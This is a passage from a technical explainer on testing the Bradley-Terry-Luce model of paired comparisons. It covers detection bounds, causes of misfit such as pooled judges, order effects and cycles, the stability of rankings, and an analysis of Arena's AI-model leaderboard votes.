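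In terms of r, the improved bound is n^(−1/4)/√k, and the classical chi-square test comes close to it when each pair has many games. On a grid of 100 items with 100 nearly even games per pair, a chi-square test at the 5% level has 80% power against departures of about 2.2 percentage points per pair. Increasing the number of items sixteenfold, to 1,600, only halves the detectable departure, to about 1.1 points.

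### Seshadri and Ugander's bounds

Seshadri and Ugander proved lower bounds for the more general problem of choices from menus of any size, but did not propose a test. They measure a departure by its total variation distance δ. When all pairs are equally likely to be drawn, δ is essentially the average absolute departure per pair, whereas Makur and Singh use the root mean square. The two measures agree if every pair is off by the same amount. If 50 of 4,950 pairs are off by 32 percentage points and the rest are exact, the root mean square is 0.032 but the average is 0.0032. Seshadri and Ugander's measure therefore gives less weight to departures concentrated in a few pairs.

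For the complete set of pairs, they show that a reliable test needs a total number of comparisons of at least a constant times

n / δ²

With k games per pair, the total number of games is proportional to n²k, so δ has to be at least a constant multiple of 1/√(nk). This is the same scaling as Makur and Singh's.

Seshadri and Ugander also start from equal items, but they hide the direction of the departures. They divide the complete graph into triangles so that each pair of items belongs to exactly one, which is possible when n leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 on division by 6. (A small adjustment covers the other odd values of n.) In each triangle, they then make each item slightly more likely to beat the next, going clockwise or anticlockwise at random. These changes leave every item's expected number of wins the same, so the win totals don't help detect them.

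For 99 items with 20 games per pair, a calculation with this construction shows that when every pair is off by 1.1 points, the error probabilities of any test sum to at least one half, even if the tester knows that the items would be equal under BTL. The corresponding figure for the idealised test above was 2.2 points, so at this sample size no test can do much better at detecting departures spread evenly over the pairs.

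To test menus of every size, the number of samples must grow roughly as 2^(n/2), where n is the number of items, apart from smaller factors. It therefore about doubles with every two additional items. Testing only pairs takes far fewer samples because it doesn't detect violations that appear only in larger menus.

Seshadri and Ugander point out that the classical likelihood-ratio test needs a number of samples proportional to the total size of all the menus, which is about n² for pairs. Their lower bound on the number of samples for a fixed δ grows only like n. Unlike the chi-square approximation, Makur and Singh's statistic allows k to stay fixed while n grows, but a complete graph still requires about n² games.

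On a single loop, Seshadri and Ugander's lower bound is proportional to 1/(n²δ²), which would make longer loops easier to test with the same total number of games. They attribute this odd result to a crude estimate of the distance from the null hypothesis. The 2025 paper's improved bound amounts to a total of about 1/r² games for a loop of any length, which agrees with the calculation of 2,200 games.

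Seshadri and Ugander suggest that an experimenter with few samples should use them all on one loop. This makes sense if departures are common throughout the data, since most loops would then contain some. But a loop through 100 items checks only one of 4,851 constraints, and a model whose departures cancel around that loop would pass the test.

### Smaller error probabilities

An error sum of one half is too high for most practical purposes. In their 2024 paper, Makur and Singh therefore bound the two error probabilities separately. On a complete graph, the cutoff first has to include an allowance of order 1/(nk) for the error in the estimated strengths. Raising it by a further u/(nk) gives a type I error probability of at most

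exp(−c u²) + C/n³

for moderate u, where c and C are unspecified constants. The first term falls quickly as the cutoff rises. The second covers the chance that the estimated strengths are badly wrong, and in this bound it doesn't shrink with more games per pair. The type II bound has a similar form, with an extra term because the statistic varies more when the departure is large.

For a fixed ε above zero, both error probabilities can approach zero as n grows, even if the number of games per pair stays fixed. On a random graph, on the order of kn log n comparisons are enough, which is also the order needed to estimate BTL strengths consistently. Makur and Singh emphasise that testing the model therefore need not require more data than fitting it. But on such a sparse graph, a fixed ε corresponds to large departures in the observed pairs.

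### Testing while the data arrive

A tester who checks a fixed 5% cutoff after every round of games has more than a 5% chance of a false alarm at some point. The 2025 paper gives a boundary for repeated checks. The tester fits the scores to the first k₁ games of each pair in each order, then computes the statistic from the k games that follow. If BTL holds, the probability that the statistic ever crosses the boundary is at most ν + exp(−t), where the tester chooses ν and t.

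The proof relies on the fact that if we compute the statistic from k + 1 games per pair and then drop one game of each pair at random, its average value stays the same. This makes the sequence of statistics a reverse martingale, and there are bounds on the chance that such a sequence ever exceeds a given level from some time onwards. Makur and Singh apply such a bound from k = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and divide the permitted error among these starting points.

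The boundary has three parts, each with an unspecified constant in front:

- t n / k₁, for the error in the fitted scores
- √M × L / k, for chance variation in the later games, where M is the number of ordered pairs and L = log(3.5 (log₂ k)² / ν)
- √(n t L / (k₁ k)), for the interaction between the two

Repeating the test as games accumulate requires little extra data. For ν = 0.05, L rises only from 6.7 at k = 10 to 8.8 at k = 1,000.

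The first part limits the test more because it doesn't depend on k. If the tester fits the scores once and then adds games only to the second group, the smallest departure the guarantee covers stays at about 1/√(nk₁), so detecting smaller ones requires more games for the fit. The best split of the data depends on the graph. On a complete graph, √M is about n, so the first two parts are similar in size and the bounds suggest an equal split. On a loop, √M is only about √(2n), which favours using more of the games for the fit.

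To use the boundary, a tester needs values for the constants. Makur and Singh estimate one of them by simulation. For a single look at the data, the 95% point of the chance variation is about 0.45 √M / k. But they drew the win probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, and outcomes vary less for lopsided pairs than for even ones. If all the pairs were even, the constant would be about 0.58, so a tester who used 0.45 would get too many false alarms.

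### Simulations and sports results

Makur and Singh checked the scaling on data with a hidden matching like the one in the lower bound. They used 12 games per pair in each order, between 32 and 128 items, and values of η from 0.16 to 0.32. Whether the error probabilities summed to more than one half depended on η but hardly on the number of items, as the theory predicts. They used η²/n as the cutoff, which a real tester could not do because η would be unknown. The experiment therefore supports the scaling but doesn't measure how the test would perform in practice. The cutoffs they simulated from BTL data were roughly proportional to 1/(nk), which also matches the theory.

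Makur and Singh also applied the test to sports results, using only the most recent year, then the last two years, and so on. The first dataset covers one-day international cricket from 1999 to 2017. They kept the eight teams that had met most often and removed ties and matches at neutral venues. The statistic was above the cutoff for most periods. They attribute this partly to home advantage, which is clearly visible in the win rates.

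For 15 American football teams between 2001 and 2016, BTL fitted well over short periods but not over long ones. In the 2025 paper, 12 National Basketball Association (NBA) teams showed the same pattern in data from 2002 to 2022. Makur and Singh attribute the poor fit over long periods to changes in team strength, which a model with a single strength per team cannot describe.

This explanation is plausible, but the pattern alone doesn't establish it. A longer period also contains more games, which makes the test more sensitive. With 15 teams, 1/√(nk) is 0.18 when every pair has met twice in each order, and 0.08 when every pair has met ten times in each order. A constant departure of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed at first and lead to a rejection later, even if no team's strength changed. To separate the two explanations, one could run the test on recent seasons and on a mixture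 of old and recent seasons with the same number of games per pair.

The good fit over short periods is also weak evidence for BTL. Singh and Davidov rejected their score model in single NBA seasons, but they used margins of victory and all 30 teams. Wins and losses carry less information than margins, and two NBA teams usually meet no more than four times in a regular season. The 2025 test uses only pairs with at least three games in a given order, so a single season provides almost no usable data.

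## Why do real data depart from the model, and what happens to the ranking?

A test that rejects the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model shows that no fixed strengths explain the results, but it doesn't show why. In the earlier triangle, A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.9 instead of the 0.845 that BTL requires. At least four causes produce exactly these numbers.

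| Cause | How it produces 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 | Information that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled judges | Half the judges follow BTL with strengths 9, 1, 1 and half with strengths 9, 9, 1 | Who judged each comparison |
| Changing strengths | B's strength rises from 1 to 9 halfway through the season | Dates |
| Order effect | A is listed first against B and C, B is listed first against C, and being first multiplies an item's odds by 0.6 | Listing order |
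| Different curve | The win probability is one half plus the difference in scores, with scores 0.4, 0.2 and 0 | Pairs with a wide range of score differences |

The win counts for the three pairs cannot distinguish between these causes, and each cause needs a different repair.

### Pooled judges

The pooled probabilities are the averages of the two groups' probabilities.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
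|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths 9, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Strengths 9, 9, 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both groups together | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The pooled data violate the loop rule even though each group satisfies it, because the rule applies to log-odds and pooling averages probabilities. Averaging the two groups' log-odds and converting back to probabilities would give 0.75, 0.75 and 0.9, which fit a BTL model with strengths 9, 3 and 1.

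Pooling two equal-sized groups that each follow BTL can produce data that violate BTL, but never a majority cycle. For the pooled judges to prefer A to B, the first group's odds of A over B must exceed the second group's odds of B over A. If this held for every pair around a cycle, the product of the first group's odds would exceed the product of the second group's reverse odds. This is impossible because both products equal one under BTL. Three groups can create a cycle. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank the items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and each gives its first, second and third items strengths of 9, 3 and 1. The pooled judges then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 53.3% of the time.

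If the data include who made each comparison, the tester can check directly whether the groups differ. If each group makes 50 comparisons per pair, with win rates equal to the probabilities above, the pooled data are the 70, 70, 90 triangle that the likelihood-ratio test did not reject. But a test of whether the two groups share the same strengths gives a statistic of about 42 on two degrees of freedom, with a p-value below one in a billion.

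Without such records, a mixture model can treat the groups as unknown. Fang and colleagues describe BTL mixtures, in which each win probability is a weighted average over several sets of strengths, and note that they are very hard to analyse. One reason is that, in the triangle, a mixture of two groups has five free parameters, two for the strengths in each group and one for the groups' relative size, but the data provide only three probabilities, so many different mixtures fit equally well. Repeated comparisons by the same judge help because they show which preferences occur together.

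### Changing strengths

If the rows of the table above are the two halves of a season instead of two groups of judges, the combined results are the same. Splitting the results by date shows that B improved, with its win rate rising from 10% to 50% against A and from 50% to 90% against C.

The schedule can make the misfit much worse. If B plays C only in the first half and A only in the second, B wins half the games against each, while A still beats C 90% of the time. A schedule can even produce a cycle among three players who are equally good when fit. Each is injured at a different time, which temporarily reduces their strength from 9 to 1. If A plays B only while B is injured, B plays C only while C is injured, and C plays A only while A is injured, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time.

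If strengths change over time, one can let each score vary smoothly, as in several models that Fang and colleagues cite, or fit BTL separately to shorter periods. Both approaches leave fewer games for estimating each score, so they work best when strengths change slowly relative to how often games are played.

### Order effects and draws

Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, adds a term for order effects to the log-odds:

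log-odds of i beating j = s_i − s_j + γz

Here z is 1 if i plays at home or comes first, and −1 if j does. The coefficient γ measures the advantage. The formula can also include other covariates (recorded circumstances of a comparison), such as the difference in the two teams' days of rest.

Yan simulated data with an order effect and fitted them with and without a term γ for that effect. Each pair was compared once, and the item with the lower number always had the advantage. The error in the plain BTL scores grew quickly with γ and did not shrink as the number of items increased, because the first item had the advantage against every opponent and the last against none. For small γ, the plain fit therefore puts the first item's score about γ too high and the last item's about γ too low, however many items there are.

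Home advantage distorts the results far less when the schedule is balanced. Suppose it multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.5, and a team would beat its opponent 80% of the time at a neutral venue. That team then wins 85.7% of the time at home and 72.7% away, for an average of 79.2%.

A covariate's effect can't be separated from the strengths if z is always the difference between a fixed attribute of i and the same attribute of j, such as the teams' budgets, because changing the scores can reproduce that effect exactly. Estimating γ can also make it impossible to test the model's fit. In the triangle above, with one listing order per pair, there is only one loop constraint, and some γ satisfies it whatever the results are. Yan proves that the estimates of the scores and γ approach the true values as the number of items grows, even with a fixed number of comparisons per pair. But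 confidence intervals for γ, unlike those for the scores, need a bias correction.

Fang and colleagues list two standard extensions of BTL that allow for draws, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. In the Davidson model, the chances of a win for i, a win for j and a draw are proportional to a_i, a_j and ν√(a_i a_j), where ν sets how common draws are. Under this model, the results follow BTL exactly once draws are left out. Another common method counts each draw as half a win, which changes the probabilities only slightly from BTL. But it also reduces the chance variation in the results, so a test that ignores this reduction will reject BTL too rarely. For example, if two equal players draw a third of their games, the variance of a result is a third smaller than it would be without draws.

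### A different curve

If each item has a score but the curve that turns score differences into probabilities is not logistic, the departures from BTL depend on the score difference. Pairs with the same score difference therefore depart from the model in the same direction. A plot of observed minus fitted win rates against the fitted score difference shows this pattern.

The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve, differs only slightly from BTL in the triangle, giving A a 0.853 probability of beating C instead of 0.845. Relative to the chance of an upset, the two models differ more in more lopsided pairs. With five items in a chain, each beating the next 70% of the time, the last item has a 3.3% chance of beating the first under BTL and 1.8% under Thurstone–Mosteller.

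Trying a few standard curves may not be enough. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes a family of curves due to Stern, in which two players score points at random at different rates and the first to reach a set number wins. The curve is logistic if that number is one and, after rescaling, approaches the normal curve as the number grows. Across the whole family, A's chance of beating C in the triangle stays between roughly 0.82 and 0.853, so none of these curves can produce 0.9.

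Yamasaki's isotonic Bradley-Terry model learns the curve from the data, requiring only that a larger score difference never lowers the win probability and that the curve treats both items alike. The fitting alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the curve fixed and adjust the scores to reduce the prediction error.
2. Hold the scores fixed, sort the observed pairs by score difference, and merge neighbouring groups of pairs whenever their average win rates are in the wrong order. Each merged group gets its average win rate, and straight lines join the groups.

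Neither step can increase the error on the data used for fitting, but the method may stop before it reaches the best solution. The learned curve can also be flat, so two items with different scores may have an even chance against each other. Yamasaki therefore ranks items by the sum of their win probabilities against all opponents instead of by their scores. The curve can also reach zero. If new data then include an outcome that the model gave zero probability, the usual likelihood-based error becomes infinite, although squared error can still be used. Yamasaki reports that learning the curve can improve predictions and rankings on simulated data and on results from Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis.

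This flexibility makes the isotonic model harder to contradict. It fits every triangle that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, including 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, but it cannot fit a cycle. Fang and colleagues suggest using Makur and Singh's tests to check strong stochastic transitivity. However, each test checks only one specified curve, so a rejection doesn't show that the data violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, with enough data, the BTL test would reject the 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 triangle.

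### Genuine cycles

Some cycles come from the items themselves, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such a cycle should persist when the tester looks separately at each group of judges, each period and each listing order. If it disappears within these subsets, a better explanation is pooling, changing strengths or the schedule.

Changing the curve cannot repair a genuine cycle, because any model with one score per item and an increasing curve is transitive. A model needs more than one number per item. For example, we can give each item a point (x_i, y_i) in a plane in addition to its score:

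log-odds of i beating j = s_i − s_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j

In this model, three items with equal scores, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.99, beat one another in a cycle with probability 0.7. For 100 items, the model has about 300 free parameters, compared with 99 for BTL and 4,950 for a general pairwise model. Fang and colleagues describe a broader approach that estimates the whole table of win probabilities by matrix completion, which fills in missing entries by assuming the table has a simple structure. Such models can predict the results in a cycle, but no ranking can agree with every pair in it.

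### Judgements that depend on one another

The causes so far change the win probabilities. Dependence between judgements can mislead a test even when the probabilities follow BTL exactly.

Suppose three items are equally popular overall, and thirty judges compare them. Ten judges are assigned to each pair, and each judge compares that pair ten times. If a judge's answers have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the variance of each pair's win rate is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be with independent answers. A nominal 5% chi-square test then rejects BTL about 31% of the time. Makur and Singh obtain cutoffs by simulating or shuffling data, but these cutoffs do not correct for the correlation, because both methods treat each comparison as an independent draw.

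Dependence can also hide a departure from BTL. Suppose each judge compares A with B and B with C, and infers the answer for A against C, without comparing them, whenever the first two answers imply one. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.7, the first two answers imply that A is better than C 49% of the time and that C is better 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the judge compares A and C directly.

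If judges choose A over C with BTL's probability of 0.845 in a direct comparison, the overall probability is also 0.845, so the probabilities still follow BTL. If they choose A only 30% of the time in a direct comparison, their preferences form a genuine cycle, but the overall rate is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.616 and the cycle disappears from the data. The inferred answers also reduce the chance variation around the loop. With three equal items, they cut its variance to a third, so a nominal 5% test rejects BTL less than 0.1% of the time.

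Researchers can prevent much of the dependence between a judge's answers when they collect the data, for example by having each judge make only one comparison or by mixing the pairs so that judges cannot easily build on earlier answers. When the data already contain several judgements by the same judge, resampling whole judges instead of single comparisons gives a more realistic measure of chance variation.

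### What a fit estimates when the model is false

Fitting software returns strengths whether or not BTL holds. With unlimited data, these strengths approach those of the closest BTL model. Which model is closest depends on the fitting criterion and on how often each pair was compared. Maximum likelihood weights every comparison equally, so pairs compared more often have more influence, whereas Yamasaki's criterion weights every observed pair equally.

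The table shows the maximum-likelihood fit to the triangle with true probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, with unlimited data but different schedules.

| Games between A and C for each game in the other pairs | Fitted A over B and B over C | Fitted A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.845 |
| 0.1 | 0.705 | 0.851 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.895 |

More games on the same schedule make these figures more precise but no closer to the truth.

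When the data contain a cycle, how often each pair plays can determine the ranking, even if the win probabilities stay the same. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. The fitted strengths are equal only if all pairs play equally often. If A and B play ten times as often as the other pairs, the fitted order is A, C, B. If B and C play ten times as often, it is B, A, C, and if C and A do, it is C, B, A.

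When BTL is false, the Markov-chain method and maximum likelihood estimate different weights. For pairwise probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 with equal numbers of games, the Markov-chain method gives fitted probabilities of 0.717, 0.743 and 0.880. Makur and Singh prove that the estimated stationary weights approach those of the true chain whether or not BTL holds. On a suitably connected graph, the relative error is at most a constant divided by √(kd), where k is the number of comparisons per pair in each order and d is the largest number of opponents any item has.

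They also show that choosing the pairs at random moves this target only slightly. If items have m opponents on average, then with high probability no weight changes by more than a constant times √(log n / m), relative to the largest weight. The guarantee does not cover pairs chosen in other ways, such as to produce close matches.

### BTL and Borda rankings

An item's Borda score is its win probability summed or averaged over all opponents, and this definition doesn't assume BTL. If every pair has been observed and BTL holds, ranking by strength or by Borda score gives the same order.

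Even if BTL is false, maximum likelihood ranks items by total wins (the Borda order), provided that every pair has been compared equally often. The fitted strengths reproduce each item's total wins, and a stronger item always has more fitted wins, so strengths and totals give the same order. Assuming the wrong curve between strength and win probability therefore cannot change the ranking in a large, balanced round-robin.

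When data depart from the model, the two standard ways of fitting BTL, maximum likelihood and the Markov chain, can rank different items first. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, A beats C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.8. A wins 57.5% of its games on average and B wins 60%, so B comes first by Borda score and by maximum likelihood. But the chain's stationary weights are 0.407 for A, 0.398 for B and 0.195 for C, which puts A first. Beating a strong opponent counts for more in the chain, and A usually beats B. Both methods still put A and B close together.

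Makur and Singh ask how far a pairwise model must be from BTL for such a reversal to happen. They construct a sequence of models in which the Borda and Markov-chain rankings put two items in opposite orders, while the normalised distance from BTL shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items. The critical threshold of their test scales the same way when the number of games per pair is fixed. They conclude that BTL rankings become less stable as the number of items grows.

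The details of the construction make this less alarming. With 100 items, the first of the two wins 42% of its games against each of fifty opponents and half its games against the rest. The second wins half its games against all but eight opponents, and has only a 1-in-800 chance of beating each of those eight. In a round-robin with one game per pair, the second item's expected number of wins is higher by only 0.01. But the Markov chain ranks it lower, because the eight opponents it almost never beats have the largest weights.

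The construction reverses two items that are practically tied. Their total wins over 99 opponents differ by 0.01, or about a hundredth of a percentage point in average win rate. It would take nearly two million complete round-robins for the difference in total wins to reach two standard errors. Their weights are also close, differing by about 0.1%.

The departures are large but concentrated in a few pairs. For 100 items, the distance that Makur and Singh use in their hypotheses, √(Σ g_ij²) / (n π_max), is about 0.036, and most of it comes from the eight pairs in which one item almost always loses. In these pairs, the losing item's win probability approaches zero as n grows, but their test guarantees require all win probabilities to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. The result therefore does not show that a reversal can occur at this scale among the models their guarantees cover.

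One weakness of Borda scores is that the ranking of two items can depend on who else is in the tournament. In the three-item example, removing C makes A the winner, because A beats B 60% of the time. Makur and Singh note that on an incomplete graph, the definition of a Borda ranking becomes ambiguous and the order can differ from the BTL order even when BTL is true. Suppose A, B and C have strengths 10, 9 and 1, A plays only B, and B plays A and C equally often. A wins 53% of its games and B wins 69%, although A is stronger. An item's average over its observed opponents is higher when they are weak, and BTL corrects for this by using indirect comparisons.

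### Rejection and practical harm

The size of a test statistic is a poor guide to how wrong the fitted probabilities are. In the pooling example, 100 comparisons per pair give no reason to reject BTL, and the fitted probability that A beats B, 0.725, is close to the pooled rate of 0.7. But the true probability is 0.9 in one group and 0.5 in the other, so the fit is wrong by about 20 percentage points for every judge. If the two rows are instead the halves of a season, the fit makes A a clear favourite even though A and B are now evenly matched.

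A test can reject a model that is still the best one available. Suppose 100 players are roughly equal and play 20 games per pair, and each win probability is three percentage points away from the closest BTL model. With so many games in total, a good test would usually reject BTL. Yet BTL's predictions would typically be off by only about 3.4 points, including the error from estimating the strengths. A general pairwise model, which uses each pair's own win rate, avoids the three-point misfit, but its predictions would typically be off by 11 points because each rate comes from only 20 games. It becomes more accurate than BTL only above roughly 270 games per pair.

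Before replacing BTL, one can fit it and the proposed replacement to part of the data and compare their predictions for the remaining games. If the aim is a ranking, one should check whether the replacement changes the order of items by more than their uncertainty. Adding a home advantage may do so when the schedule is unbalanced, but using a slightly different win-probability curve will not when the schedule is balanced. The held-out games should also match the intended use. If they come from the same mixture of judges as the fitting data, they will not reveal that the predictions are wrong for each group.

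## What can such a test say about arena rankings of AI models?

Arena is a public website where people compare AI models, and its rankings are among the most influential uses of the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang and colleagues, describes the original design. A user types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena calls each comparison a battle. The site still works this way, but it has changed how it chooses pairs, weights votes and reports uncertainty.

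### From votes to scores

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least one publicly available model in every battle and two in at least 20% of battles. The other battles can include an unreleased model under an anonymous label. A public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The policy's 30 April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), cited extra battles for new and leading models as an example of such an adjustment.

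Arena fits BTL to the votes and puts the scores on the chess scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 20 points therefore means winning about 53% of decisive votes. Arena says it uses BTL because the model has a long record with pairwise comparisons, is quick to compute, and is easy to extend. None of these reasons concerns whether the votes follow the model. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024), a post on Arena's blog, does say that the fitted scores converge to the true ones "when such a θ∗ exists", meaning when the votes follow BTL.

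In the battles that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses, 18.7% of votes are ties and 17.0% call both answers bad, so about 36% have no winner. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scoring rule, which in effect counts a tie as half a win for each side. How far this moves the data away from BTL depends on how the tie rate varies between pairs. Suppose the decisive votes in a triangle follow BTL with win rates of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845. If 36% of votes in every pair have no winner and count as half wins, the rates become 0.628, 0.628 and 0.721, but BTL requires the last to be 0.740. If ties are rarer in uneven matches, as in the Davidson model, the discrepancy is only about 0.2 percentage points.

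Arena adjusts for style by adding covariates to the log-odds, like the home-advantage term described earlier. These include the differences in length and number of headings between the two answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two more such terms in May 2026, when the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. In those votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same organisation as the model that had been answering earlier in the chat. Because Arena now fits a coefficient for each of these corrections instead of using plain BTL, a test of its present scoring would have to include them in the null hypothesis.

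LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes another change, which weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often that matchup appears. This makes the scores somewhat less precise but reduces the influence of the schedule, which affects the fitted scores when BTL is false. According to Arena's current policy, the weights keep scores unbiased however Arena chooses the pairs. That can't be true for pairs with no votes, because there is nothing to weight.

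LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboards, uses a formula to calculate a confidence interval for each model's score. LMArena then derives a range of possible ranks for each model from these intervals. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above its lower end. LMArena calls two models tied if their ranges of ranks overlap, which counts too many models as tied. With intervals of 10 to 12, 7 to 11 and 5 to 8, the first and third models both have rank 2 in their range, although the first model's whole interval lies above the third's. The intervals also describe only how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, and don't include the error that remains when no scores fit the votes.

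### The test on LMSYS votes

Makur and Singh applied their 2025 test to a public set of votes from the LMSYS leaderboard. They kept the listing order, so "i against j" meant that i's answer came first. They tested the 5 models that appeared most often in the data, then the top 7, and so on up to the top 21, against both BTL and Thurstone–Mosteller. They repeated each test with different random splits of the votes into a fitting half and a testing half, using cutoffs from simulated data.

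For small groups of AI models, about 10% of the splits gave a statistic above the cutoff, compared with about 60% for 21 models. Makur and Singh conclude that both statistical models fit small groups well but not large ones, and they suggest that a rating system with several tiers should use groups of about nine.

They also interpret the 60% as an estimate of the test's power, which would leave a 40% chance that the data lie within normal variation of BTL. But all the splits reuse the same votes, so an unusual set of votes affects all of them. The share of splits that reject BTL does not give the rejection rate in fresh data or the probability that BTL is true.

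The shares would vary even among datasets that follow BTL, with an average of 5% if the cutoff is correct. If all the models were equally good and every pair had the same number of votes, the statistics from two random splits of 21 models would have a correlation of about 0.2. About one BTL dataset in ten would then have a share of 10% or more, so the small groups give little evidence of misfit. Fewer than one in a thousand would have a share of 60%.

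That makes the result for 21 models look like strong evidence against BTL, but real votes are unevenly spread and not fully independent. A weaker bound requires only that the share average 5%, in which case it can reach 60% in at most one dataset in twelve.

Another problem with the advice about groups of nine is that the test detects the same departure from BTL less often in smaller groups. If all pairs have votes in both orders, the test has 16 constraints with five models, 64 with nine and 400 with 21. If every pair departed from BTL by the same amount and had the same number of votes in every group, and 60% of splits exceeded the cutoff with 21 models, about 18% would exceed it with nine and 10% with five. This is close to what Makur and Singh found, so their results don't show that BTL describes nine models better than 21. Doubling the votes per pair would raise the 18% to about 42%.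 The assumption of equal votes is a simplification, since the models they added to the larger groups had fewer votes, and some of the increase with group size may reflect a worse fit.

The test also doesn't identify how the data depart from the model. The data record which answer was listed first, so an advantage for the first answer is enough to cause a rejection, even though adding one coefficient to the model would account for it.

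### Near-copies and cycles

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, a preprint from November, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether votes between similar models depart from BTL. When two models are nearly identical, voters compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one may win more often than BTL predicts from their scores. They labelled each pair as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from one lab, or unrelated. They then allowed a separate multiplier on the BTL log-odds for each kind of related pair, with the multiplier fixed at 1 for unrelated pairs.

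Their main dataset has 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. The multipliers below come from the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, and from a smaller release of 2025 votes.

| Relation | 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Ties counted as half wins | 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
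| Same lab, other generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The effect persists when Bakshi and colleagues give every model a separate score each week, so changes over time don't explain it. They can't tell whether the models' similarity affects individual votes or whether differences between voters create a similar pattern when votes are pooled. The effect is weaker when ties count as half wins, as they do in Arena's scoring.

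Comparing the log-odds in direct battles with the log-odds implied by shared opponents checks the loop rule on triangles. For unrelated pairs, the slope was 0.99, where BTL predicts 1. But the slope describes an average over pairs, so individual pairs can still deviate from BTL's prediction in both directions.

Another of their figures suggests that they do. In the older data, Pearson's statistic was 1.71 times its degrees of freedom. With about 2,500 degrees of freedom, chance would keep that ratio between roughly 0.94 and 1.06, so the classical test strongly rejects the fit. In the 2025 votes the ratio was 1.13, just outside the range for chance. Yet if misfit explains the whole excess, the typical departure from the model is about two percentage points in both datasets. The test rejects the fit much more strongly in the older data because they contain 13 times as many decisive votes. Some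 of the excess may come from people who voted many times or from changes in the mix of prompts.

Departures of this size hardly affect the ranking. On the older data, correcting for related models moved scores by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. The departures have more effect on the predicted odds between related models, which on held-out votes were about 9% too close to even on the log-odds scale. A lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one does better with direct votes between the two. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within three points, while scores based on other opponents stayed 2.5 points off however many votes there were.

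None of this requires cycles, because multiplying log-odds by a positive constant never changes the favourite. The multiplication can still break strong stochastic transitivity. If A leads its sibling B by 0.5 in log-odds score and an unrelated model C by 0.55, applying the multiplier of 1.37 to the sibling pair means A beats B 66% of the time but beats C, the slightly weaker model, only 63% of the time. Yamasaki's isotonic model can't fit that pattern either, since it doesn't allow the win rate to fall as the score difference grows.

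Bakshi and colleagues also fitted a model that allows cycles. On held-out votes, the flexible models that learned from the votes alone reduced prediction error by at most 0.02%, and they did worse than plain BTL on pairs that were not in their training data. This is good evidence against strong, stable cycles in the pooled votes. It is weaker evidence against weak cycles or cycles among a few AI models, because these would barely change an average over more than a million votes. It is no evidence about cycles in one person's choices on one prompt.

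Bakshi and colleagues' experiment with AI judges tests Luce's axiom, which can't be tested using only votes between two answers. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four AI judges picked the best of two or three answers. Under the axiom, the odds that a judge picks an unrelated model R over model S should not depend on the third answer. Those odds rose by about 10% when the third answer came from a near-copy of S instead of another unrelated model of similar strength, because the near-copy took votes mainly from S. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average rise was only 3%, with an interval that included zero. So part of the violation may come from pooling prompts on which S and its near-copy are both strong with prompts on which both are weak. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that BTL scores predict choices among more than two answers, but it isn't evidence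 that AI judges have cyclic preferences.

### Models that never met

The 129 models in the older data form 8,256 pairs, but only 32% of those pairs had at least 50 decisive votes. In the 2025 release, 71% of the 1,378 pairs had at least 30 decisive votes. No test can check the pairs with no votes, because their win probabilities don't affect the votes on other pairs.

Some pairs of models will never be compared directly, because Arena can retire a model when its maker releases a newer one in the same series, or when cheaper and better models exist. For example, a model retired in 2024 will never be compared with one released in 2026, so the difference between their scores depends entirely on chains of comparisons through other models and on the assumption that log-odds add up along those chains. If a newer version replaces an older one before the two have been compared often, they are exactly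 the kind of pair for which BTL predictions were furthest off.

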